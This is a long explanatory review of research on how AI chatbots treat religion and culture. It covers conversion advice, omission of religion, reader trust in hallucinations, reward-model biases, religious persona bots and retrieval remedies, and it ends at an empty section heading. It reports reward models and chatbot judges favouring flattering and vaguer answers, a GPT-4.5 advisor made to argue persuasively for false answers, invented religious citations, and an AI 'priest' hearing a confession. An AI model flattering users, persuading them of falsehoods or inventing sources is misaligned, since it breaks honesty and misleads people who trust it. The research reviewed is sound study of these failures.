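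Models readily supported people who wanted to become agnostics or atheists, but they gave even more support to those who wanted to stop being one. In an invented example, support averages 5.0 for joining agnosticism and 5.4 for leaving it, compared with 4.6 for joining Catholicism and 4.0 for leaving it. Agnosticism has the higher joining score, but its preference, the joining score minus the leaving score, is −0.4, while Catholicism's is +0.6. The published pattern is similar. Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism had the highest average preferences, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest. A headline that models favor agnosticism can be accurate only if it counts encouragement to join and ignores encouragement to leave.

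All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses on this measure. The odds that a model would encourage someone to join the Witnesses were 67% lower than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher.

The models differed in how they treated most other religions, so the averages don't reliably describe any one chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. Grok 4.20 favoured atheism and agnosticism, contrary to the average, and treated religions more unequally than any other model. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion in general, while the rest tended to encourage it. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that post-training shapes this behaviour, because the raw training data alone seem unlikely to produce such differences between models.

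The researchers do not call the unequal treatment a bias. Some religions don't seek converts, and some are hard to leave. When a simulated Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of the psychological harm that former members report. GPT-5.4 gave a Protestant a similar warning about shunning. These warnings may be fair if models apply them equally to other groups with similar practices, which this study didn't test. Leaving agnosticism usually doesn't mean leaving an organisation, so one would expect less caution about it.

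The objection about wording is weaker against this study than against the opinion audit. The study varied how certain the user was, how attached they were to their old religion, and whether their family was supportive. The ratings shifted, but the religions kept roughly the same relative positions. However, these variations covered only three models and four religions. The scoring also depends heavily on GPT-5.4, which was one of the tested models and whose instructions described the task as detecting bias. Six people checked 28 of the answers, and 88% of GPT-5.4's ratings fell within a point of their consensus. That is good agreement for strong encouragement or discouragement, but less reassuring for the small differences between most religions.

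### Everyday questions without religion

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) examined how often models mention religion when the user hasn't. They belong to the same consortium of Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). They asked 27 models 150 questions, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, giving full credit for any mention of a religious idea, practice or leader. On average, 8.4% of answers contained one.

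For comparison, 1,125 American adults each read 10 questions and rated whether they would expect religion in an answer, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The researchers converted both sets of ratings to yes or no. The table combines figures from Axios and Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026).

| Subject | People who expected religion | Answers that mentioned it |
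|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

These gaps are larger than a random set of personal questions would produce. Wingate and colleagues began with a public collection of about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations. They used software to filter it, with instructions to keep only questions that probably couldn't be answered completely without religion or spirituality. After adding questions from religious contributors, they had 343, and for the final test they kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models. This is a reasonable way to find a model's weak points, but it guarantees a large gap. Some questions will also have qualified by chance, since only about 33 people rated each one.

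The full set of 343 is therefore more informative about whether models mention religion when it is relevant. Across it, the correlation between people's expectations and models' behaviour was only 0.257, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models mentioned religion less than people expected, and the questions on which they did mention it were a poor match for those on which people most expected it.

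The paper contradicts itself about where the omission is worst. According to its summary, models are more likely to mention religion when answering abstract questions about death and meaning than practical ones about grief or marriage. But its results for the 150 questions, like the figures in the table, show the opposite for grief. The selection of questions may explain the contradiction. If models mentioned religion when answering many existential questions, those questions had a small mismatch and would have dropped out of the final test. The claim that models treat religion as philosophy and not as practical help may be true of the larger set of questions, but the final test doesn't support it.

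The scoring is also stricter than its description suggests. In one published example, a user who had made many mistakes in the past year asked what to do. GPT-5.4 recommended talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor", yet the answer scored zero for religion. Many readers would count a spiritual advisor as a religious leader. If the judge often scored answers this way, the true rate of mentions is somewhat higher than 8.4%, though probably still far below what people expected.

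The survey has a more basic weakness as a standard for chatbots, which is that it asked about questions that "may come up in conversation between two ordinary people" and never mentioned AI. People may expect a friend to bring up God and still not want a chatbot to do so. The average rating was about 3, which means "maybe", and the paper doesn't explain whether a "maybe" counted as a yes or a no in the percentages. More religious respondents expected more religion, although nonreligious respondents also gave moderate ratings.

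All the respondents lived in the United States, which is more religious than most rich countries. A survey in Japan or the Czech Republic might find much lower expectations, and one in Pakistan or Nigeria much higher ones. The questions are slanted too. Religious contributors supplied 41 of the final 150, 26 of them from Latter-day Saint materials and none from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist sources. The results are good evidence that models seldom raise religion unprompted in English, but they aren't a worldwide standard for how often models should.

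### Whether a secular default is bias or restraint

Critics of the secular default argue that it only looks neutral, because advice to see a therapist but never a rabbi or an imam favours one kind of help. Brown (2026) argues in *Is AI really neutral about religion?* that answers can sound objective and still steer people away from religious perspectives. The effect could be large because so many people consult the same few models. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the documents that set out how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should behave. They suspect that the omission is a by-product of training for safe, therapeutic advice, not a sign of hostility to religion.

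One argument against raising religion unprompted is that the model doesn't know the user's background. A user who asks about grief may be devout, may have left a strict religious community, or may never have been religious. The researchers acknowledge that unrequested talk of prayer can feel like proselytising. A model that raises religion must also choose which one to mention, and the study of conversion gives little reason to trust it with that choice. According to Deseret News, Grok 4.20 was one of the two models that did best at mentioning religion, but its advice on conversion was the most uneven.

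Believers can also ask for a religious answer. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models for a French-language evangelical organisation and found that the models' ethics scores changed significantly when the prompt included "according to Christianity". They still find it unhelpful that models answer basic questions of theology and ethics by listing many views. Their objection differs from the consortium's, since an answer listing five religions' views would earn full marks in the consortium's test but might disappoint an evangelical reader.

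Whether a model should mention religion depends partly on the question. When someone asks how to cope after an affair, adding "or a religious leader, if you have one" may help a believer and gives a secular reader only a few extra words to read. But the consortium's test also includes "How old is the universe?", and the researchers count GPT-5.4's answer of 13.8 billion years as an omission because it doesn't mention creation stories. The secular answer to that question is correct and complete, though many Americans may expect religion to come up.

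Wingate and colleagues write that they don't want religion in every answer. They suggest a model could offer it as one resource or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective. Their scoring doesn't test whether a model mentions religion appropriately, because a model that recommended prayer to everyone would get a perfect score. A fairer test would include questions where people don't want religion mentioned, and would let users with different beliefs compare actual answers with and without it.

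## Why readers miss the errors

Readers who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar rite see the finished text but not the probabilities the model used to generate it. They judge whether to believe the answer by its grammar, detail, length and tone, and by any sources it names, but none of these gets worse when the model lacks information about the rite.

### What readers go by

Suppose an answer about a small hill community's harvest rite gives the month, the title of the elder who presides and the three grains that families offer to their ancestors. If a person wrote this, the details would suggest that they had visited the community or at least read a book about it. A model can produce an invented title as easily as a real one, and it can fill five paragraphs without any more information about the rite. It can also imitate the form of a reference when there is no real source, as the invented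 hadith showed.

Some details come from stereotypes. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes how GPT-4o, asked for a story with a Black protagonist, fills it with words like "finna" and "chile". The paper treats such caricatures and confident factual errors as the same fault, a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. The dialect words may even make the story seem better informed to a reader outside the community.

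People do catch some errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and 58% of those said they recognised the errors by their poor content. One wrote that the answers "contradicted common sense", but an invented title for an elder wouldn't contradict anything an outsider knows. Another participant had noticed no hallucinations but couldn't rule them out, which shows the basic weakness of asking people about errors they may have missed. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) addresses missed errors more directly, reporting that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

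### What models know and what readers think they know

A model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches readers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to its answer, then had the model write an explanation. In the first experiment, 122 American adults each read 40 explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

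The table compares how well the models' probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.59 means that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (mini) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

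Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so people used to better answers would guess too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Readers' average score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

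On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%, so following the model was usually sensible. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at judging the model's answers, although the researchers didn't test their actual knowledge.

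### A good record and an unfamiliar question

These readers never learned which answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much that matters. In their first three experiments, psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. GPT-4.5 then advised each student on five of the questions, under instructions to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. It was right in all of the first four conversations for some groups and wrong in all four for others.

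The table shows how often students adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation, when the advisor always disagreed with them. In experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one they had felt unsure about, and the advisor argued for the right answer about half the time. In experiment 3, it was one they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the advisor was always wrong.

| Experiment | Told the right answers? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
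|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Students who never saw the right answers evidently gave at least as much weight to an advisor that had been wrong four times as to one that had been right four times.

Feedback protected students from a consistently wrong advisor, but it made them more likely to accept errors from a usually reliable one. In the first experiment, 24 students saw the advisor proved right four times, and 96% of them then accepted a false answer it argued for. Someone who checks a chatbot's claims about Diwali and Christmas, finds them correct and then asks about a village festival is in a similar position. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and only falls with evidence of error. Their third experiment suggests that trust can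 also rise, since the reliable advisor persuaded 67% of students who had seen its answers confirmed but only 38% of those who hadn't.

Knowledge gave students some protection. In the first conversation of experiments 1 and 2, which was about a question they felt sure of, the advisor persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they felt unsure about, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones.

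GPT-4.5 was trying to persuade the students, whereas an ordinary chatbot that gives a wrong answer is not. In the third experiment, only 17% adopted the wrong answer when the advice was a single line with no argument, compared with 42% after a conversation. A brief error about a feast day may therefore mislead fewer people than the highest figures suggest. In a fourth experiment, where students did see the right answers, they trusted the AI advisor 83% of the time and a human advisor 65%.

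### Stated uncertainty and named sources

A chatbot could put its uncertainty into words. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". The researchers then estimated the effect of wording that matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where it did. Readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in these ratings than with the ordinary explanations. Their own answers were no more accurate, because recognising a doubtful answer didn't tell them the right one. Someone preparing a funeral would still benefit, since they could check a doubtful answer with a relative or a priest.

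In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), just over 200 people made decisions with AI advice and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. The system's certainty affected their confidence more than its correctness did. Their average confidence was about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, compared with 5.8 when the advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, without improving accuracy. Hedging probably helps only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones, because a caution on every answer about religion would make readers doubt the good answers too.

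In real conversations, chatbots often appeal to authority without giving a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges recorded between 2023 and 2025, about 369,000 of which had an answer that the user could check and a relevant reply. Of the answers in this smaller group, 31.9% referred to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A manual check suggested that about a third of these references were false matches, which still leaves about 16 for every answer with a web address. The saved conversations may also have lost sources that were on the screen, since only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search service built around citations, contain an address. The real gap is therefore probably smaller.

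Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. They were about 10% more likely to ask for support, rather than carry on, when an answer expressed uncertainty than when it didn't. But a user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" is relying on the same system that may have made the mistake. Biswas and Lin could not see whether users looked anything up elsewhere, and they did not examine religious conversations separately.

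People notice weak sourcing when researchers ask them to look for it. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), 193 people tried to provoke errors from chatbots and then rated the answers from −1 to +1. On average, they gave factual accuracy 0.34, the ability to verify sources 0.18 and freedom from misleading presentation 0.09. Participants rated the facts higher than the sources they would have needed to confirm them, and nobody checked the answers.

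### How training strengthens the cues

Post-training can reward the features that readers mistake for knowledge. Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, which then scores answers automatically. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four open reward models and three chatbots used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People also judged 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

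The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people about jargon and vagueness more than half the time. The chatbots chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

Of the features studied, reward models matched human preferences most closely on lists. In the ratings used to train them, when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Lists may have been more common in better answers, but a reward model can learn to favour the list itself, and to favour it more strongly than people do.

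A numbered list of seven wedding steps looks complete, even if half the families in the region leave out two of them. Vague statements also hide ignorance, because they are hard to prove wrong. For example, "Families mark the day with prayers, music and a shared meal" fits almost any festival. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less for this reason.

Their questions were ordinary chatbot requests, opinions and questions about language technology, so applying their findings to festivals is an inference. They also tested the scorers rather than chatbots trained with them, and did not measure how much longer or vaguer that training makes a chatbot's answers. Steyvers and colleagues likewise suspect that human ratings make explanations overconfident. They suggest that overconfidence also arises because, once a model has written an answer, the most likely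 continuation is text that supports it. Tests that reward guessing add to the problem by discouraging answers such as "I don't know."

### When the user starts from a false belief

Sometimes the user makes the first error. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. In one task, the user states a belief and then asks the model whether they hold it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. In the final version, published in November 2025 as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

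According to the press release in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, the models corrected the user's false belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it. Scimex's own introduction reports the opposite, that they "failed to correct the false belief". The press release also reports that models from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user stated it in the first person. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

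The study did not focus on religion, but it suggests that a model will often correct a user who writes "I believe that Sikhism is a branch of Islam". This helps if the model has the right fact, but a model that has learned only the more common version might "correct" the date that someone in Kolkata gives for the Bengali new year to the one used in Bangladesh. Statements of faith raise a different problem, because a person who writes "I believe that Jesus rose from the dead" may want advice about Easter rather than a discussion of historical evidence.

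False beliefs also appear as assumptions in questions. A user may ask why Sikhs follow Islamic law without writing "I believe". In the test of Islamic law described earlier, some models accepted most of the false premises. A preference for flattering answers would also make a model more likely to accept a user's assumption. A model could therefore correct a belief when the user states it but still rely on it when a question assumes it. These studies did not test the same errors in both forms.

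### Why cultural answers are hard to check

None of the experiments on trust focused on local customs or religious practice. The closest was by Steyvers and colleagues, whose trivia questions included culture and society as one of seven topics. The main results probably carry over, because readers judge an answer about a rite by the same cues. If anything, errors about culture should be harder to catch.

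A physics student can sometimes notice a mistake by reasoning through a puzzle, but nobody can work out from first principles which day a village holds its festival. Outsiders are like the students who felt unsure, who found true answers no more persuasive than false ones. A member of the community might recognise the error at once but may never see it, because a chatbot gives its answer privately to one user. An error in a public encyclopedia, by contrast, stays on a page that anyone can read and correct.

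Belonging to a community doesn't guarantee the relevant knowledge either. Someone who has attended dozens of weddings may know what the couple wear but not which medieval jurist required a particular contract term. They may also assume an unfamiliar detail is another region's custom. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the advisor talked many students out of correct answers they had felt sure of. The questions were designed to be tricky, so people may well be harder to talk out of what they remember of their own family's rites.

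Some answers are also hard to check because their sources are oral or untranslated. If elders pass on a rite orally, an online search that finds nothing doesn't show that a model invented it. If the only account is in an untranslated Bangla book, someone who reads only English can't use it without help. Hasan and colleagues needed local books and oral tradition to write some of their Bengali questions, and few people would consult such sources to check one answer.

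Readers who act on a wrong answer may still not discover the mistake. Hosts may be too polite to tell a guest that a gift is unsuitable, and a family that divides an inheritance wrongly may never find out. No published experiment seems to have compared how well insiders and outsiders spot a chatbot's errors about a culture, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Chatbots that speak as clergy or gods

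Some developers add the authority of a religious figure to the ordinary cues. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the law professor Scott Shapiro call programs that do this "godbots" (University of Michigan, 2023). An early example is GitaGPT, which imitates the Hindu god Krishna. A software engineer in Bengaluru launched it in February 2023. According to The Quint, its search box reads "What troubles you, my child?" Its answers draw on one English edition of the *Bhagavad Gita*, by the founder of the Hare Krishna movement. Other Hindu schools interpret many of the same verses differently, but a user who asks Krishna for advice may not realise that the answer reflects one edition.

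Asia Times (2026) reports that similar chatbots now exist for all the major religions, including QuranGPT, the Sikh KhalsaGPT and a chatbot of the rabbi Nechemia Coopersmith. Some come from religious organisations. According to tportal's *Što se dogodi kada umjetna inteligencija počne govoriti u ime Boga* (2026), the Redeemed Christian Church of God, a Pentecostal church that claims almost 9 million members, developed "Apostle Stephen". Commercial developers make others. North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel* reports that no church had created or endorsed the five popular Jesus chatbots tested by the South African philosopher Anné Verhoef. Verhoef found that they projected intellectual authority and theological certainty.

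An American company called Just Like Me sells video calls with an AI Jesus for $1.99 a minute. Its developers trained the model on the King James Bible and on sermons but have not identified the preachers, according to the Associated Press report *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus*, published by KSL. Users therefore can't tell which denomination's theology they are hearing. "You do feel a little accountable to the AI," the chief executive, Chris Breed, said in CKOM's version of the report.

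Labels don't always make it obvious that a persona is AI-generated. *AI Spiritual Advisors*, published by Amazing Facts, a Christian ministry opposed to such figures, describes Yang Mun, an AI-generated Buddhist monk with 2.5 million followers whose account carries a small "AI Content" label. An AI "Rabbi" Goldman mixed Jewish tropes with conspiracy theories and financial advice, and gained millions of followers too. By contrast, *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026, America Magazine) reports that Shaykh AI, which is based on the teachings of a Sufi teacher in Vancouver, tells users "I am not a human being or a spiritual authority myself".

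The same article describes Father Justin, an AI character that looked and spoke like a priest. The website Catholic Answers introduced it in April 2024, and it heard at least one user's confession, although in Catholic teaching only an ordained priest can give absolution. The mistake was about what the chatbot could do, so quoting the catechism accurately would not have prevented it.

Religious leaders and believers disagree about how useful these tools are. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda told Anis that AI may help with information and training but "can't actually transmit spirituality". According to the article, a guru is expected to have lived the teachings, not just to find the right passage. In *When machines speak as gods*, published in a Muslim weekly, Ahmad (2025) writes that direct communication with the divine has historically been an honour reserved for prophets and saints.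 Sixto Porras, a regional director of the evangelical organisation Focus on the Family, warned families not to let algorithms replace spiritual discernment, according to Christian Daily International's *'An AI neither understands nor feels'*.

Some believers use ordinary chatbots despite such advice. The Japan Times interviewed Nica, a 28-year-old Anglican from the Philippines who studies scripture with ChatGPT almost daily, although her pastor wants her to stop. She has human mentors too, and calls the chatbot "an added layer". That seems safer than relying only on the chatbot, provided she checks some of its answers with her mentors.

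These reports don't show that a persona makes people believe more errors. Some users may find a talking Jesus less credible than a plain chatbot. Researchers could test this by giving people the same wrong answer with and without the persona. But a persona does make disagreement within a religion harder to express. Rabbi Gilah Langner told The Japan Times that Jewish law has many interpretations. An ordinary chatbot can list several of them, but a chatbot speaking as Krishna can't easily add that commentators disagree about what Krishna meant.

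## What reduces the errors, and by how much

Researchers have tested four main remedies: naming a culture in the prompt, having several copies of a model answer from different viewpoints, using software to look up trusted texts, and having a second system check the finished answer. Each acts at a different stage of the process, so none covers every kind of failure.

| Measure | Failures it can reduce | Failures it leaves |
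|---|---|---|
| Naming a country or culture | Skewed depiction, substitution | Invented facts |
| Several assigned viewpoints | Skewed depiction, omission | Invented facts, which may increase |
| Retrieval from trusted texts | Invented facts, altered quotations, some substitution | Skewed defaults, omission |
| Checking the finished answer | Invented facts, false attributions | Skewed depiction, omission |

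Verbalized sampling and requests for variety also act on a model's default output, while penalties for wrong guesses encourage abstention.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling a model whose point of view to take. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tested it on five OpenAI models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and later versions of the study cover models up to GPT-4o (May 2024). All five models are now out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Users can still try the method without technical skill.

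The researchers used ten questions from surveys of values in 107 countries and territories, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The answers place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and concern for the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Five models first answered as an average human being, with no country named, and all of them came closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

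For each country, the researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living there.

| Model | Average distance by default | With the country named | Countries with a closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Tao and colleagues found that naming the country reduced the average distance by 35% to 39% in the three later models and by only 12% to 16% in the earlier two. This reduction is a better measure of progress than the share of countries where the match improved, which they emphasise. That share was 71% to 81% with the later models, but it was already 80% with GPT-3.

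GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The default answers already matched Finland closely, so they had almost no room to improve, but 2.43 is about as far as GPT-4o had been from the average country by default. The model may have exaggerated whatever its training text presents as typically Finnish, though the study didn't test this. Its distance from Taiwan also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the default answers had matched Taiwan poorly.

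Each country is a single point on this map, so a model could match Nigeria's average without answering like either a typical Nigerian Muslim or a typical Nigerian Christian. The test also measured only values, and a model that imitates a country's values well may still get facts about its weddings wrong.

More recently, Shankar and colleagues found a similar benefit from naming the culture when they compared models with Asian opinion polls. Naming the culture seems to help less with facts. In the Bengali test by Hasan and colleagues, models still made many substitutions when their instructions named the community. The researchers didn't ask the same questions without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat. Training models with culture labels, which applies a similar idea, also improved their judgements about social norms but not their everyday knowledge.

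### Several viewpoints in one answer

A user who asks whether museums should return artefacts taken in colonial times may want more than one country's view. Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026), in *WorldView-Bench*, wrote 175 open questions of this kind with the help of a language model. GPT-4o then found the cultural references in each answer and sorted them into eight classes: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and other. If p_i is the share of references in class i and n is the number of classes, the score is

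spread = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_n ln p_n) ÷ ln n

An answer with eight Western references scores 0. One with four Western and four Islamic references scores 0.33, and one with a single reference from each class scores 1.

Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 0.13, and most of their references outside the "other" class were Western. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) that asked for many traditions and ways of knowing raised the average to 0.26, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 0.56. The researchers then gave separate copies of GPT-4o personas from different cultures and had another copy merge their contributions. This setup scored 0.94.

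Mushtaq and colleagues describe this as a rise in inclusivity from 13% to 94%, but the score isn't a percentage. They also compare an average of eight models with GPT-4o alone, which had the third-highest default score.

The score of 0.94 reflects the design more than it reflects GPT-4o. If seven named cultures each received a seventh of the references and the "other" class received none, the score would be ln 7 ÷ ln 8, or 0.94. The paper reports a share of about 14%, or one seventh, for each culture. The personas therefore contributed almost equally, as their instructions implied.

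The test doesn't show whether the added content was accurate, because the benchmark has no reference answers. The Islamic persona has instructions to cite the Qur'an, the hadith and scholars such as the medieval theologian al-Ghazali, but no texts to look up. An invented saying of al-Ghazali would raise the score as much as a real one. Pressure for variety could easily lead to more inventions, as with the character names in fiction.

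Readers don't always need equal shares either. One question is whether artificial intelligence can become conscious, and a good answer might not need a Latin American reference. Since a single persona represents all of Islam, an answer can also score close to 1 while leaving out every disagreement between Muslim schools of law.

### Looking up the answer

Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Ansari*, report that in mid-2025 ChatGPT's answers to users listed washing the knees as a preferred step of the ritual washing before prayer. They say no verse, hadith or school of law mentions this step. Retrieval is meant to prevent this kind of error, since a model given a passage that lists the steps is unlikely to add another.

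In standard retrieval, software converts the question and every passage in a library into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In agentic retrieval, the model runs the searches itself and can search again before it answers if a passage is missing something.

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 short-answer questions in Arabic and English. The retrieval library held the 6,236 verses of the Qur'an, and standard retrieval supplied the five closest to each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both languages.

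| Model | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Agentic retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B, after extra training | 39.6 | 40.8 | not given |
| Fanar 1 9B, after extra training | 38.2 | 41.2 | not given |
| Qwen3 4B, after extra training | 30.8 | 38.9 | 48.9 |
| Fanar 2 27B | 48.7 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

Qwen3's score rose from 21.9% to 30.8% when the researchers trained it further on Islamic questions, then to 38.9% when they added retrieval. Retrieval therefore accounts for 8 of the 17 points, though the paper's introduction attributes the whole gain to it. ALLaM's gain of about 1 point means little, because GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human graders on only 79% of a sample.

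Qwen3 with standard retrieval answered that the time for *Fajr*, the dawn prayer, begins at dawn, "i.e., sunrise time". Fajr begins at true dawn, when light first spreads along the horizon, and its time ends at sunrise. Someone who followed this answer would pray too late every day, and in Ramadan would still be eating after the fast had begun. With agentic retrieval, the same model gave the right answer and cited Qur'an 2:187.

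The search step was weak at finding relevant passages. In a separate test, the search software scored 0.138 on a scale where 1 means that every relevant passage comes at the top of the list. Repeated searching partly compensates for this but takes longer. Qwen3 made an average of six searches or other look-ups per question, and its response time rose from 0.52 to 3.45 seconds.

The Qur'an alone is also too limited a source for this test. About a quarter of the questions concern inheritance law, and many others depend on hadith or jurists' books. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which means their results probably understate how much retrieval could help with a fuller collection.

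### Choosing a tool for each kind of question

*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first sorts each question into one of nine kinds. Verses must be quoted exactly, so the system copies them from a database. For an inheritance case, a language model identifies the relatives and ordinary software calculates their shares. For a ruling, the system retrieves legal documents and attaches citations. The table compares the system's accuracy with that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and of Fanar, the Arabic model it uses.

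| Test | Fanar alone | Fanar-Sadiq | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicFaithQA, short answers | 48.2% | 65.4% | 56.6% |
| FatwaQA, religious rulings | 44.5% | 65.1% | 67.0% |
| PalmX, Islamic culture | 72.5% | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| IslamTrust, Islamic values | 83.2% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| QIAS, inheritance law | 63.5% | 72.2% | 94.5% |

The tools improved Fanar's score on every test, and by about 17 and 21 points on the two where systems had to write their own answers. But Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on rulings and far better on inheritance. A stronger model can evidently make up for lacking a specialised system, at least on these questions.

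The inheritance result is surprising because the system has a calculator, so the mistakes probably occur before or after the arithmetic. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the system calculates the shares correctly and then picks the wrong multiple-choice option. It may also miss a relative, or fail to identify the question as one about inheritance, since the sorter was right on only 90.1% of 700 test questions. If the options are the main problem, families who ask for the shares directly will get better answers than the score suggests.

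When Sunni schools disagree about a case, the calculator returns both results, for example the Hanafi division and the majority's. This addresses the error of presenting a disputed ruling as settled, but the calculator covers only Sunni law.

Some questions need two passages, the first of which is needed to find the second. A user might ask where the author of *Al-Iqtisad* was born. If no passage in the library contains both the title and the birthplace, the first search finds only the author's name, Sheikh Tusi, and a second search for his biography finds the city of Tus. *FARSIQA* (Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) introduces a Persian system that works this way. The system splits a question into up to four searches, checks whether the results are sufficient and searches again if they aren't, for up to three rounds.

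On 800 questions, this raised the share of correct answers from 55.3% with simple retrieval to 74.3%. A fourth round added almost nothing. The system also turned away 97% of questions it shouldn't answer, compared with 57% for simple retrieval. One of these asked about the meaning of Japan's flag. Noticing that a flag has nothing to do with Islam is much easier than noticing that no source describes a particular village's funeral, so the 97% is weak evidence that the system would decline to answer when its sources lack the cultural information.

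### Errors that remain after retrieval

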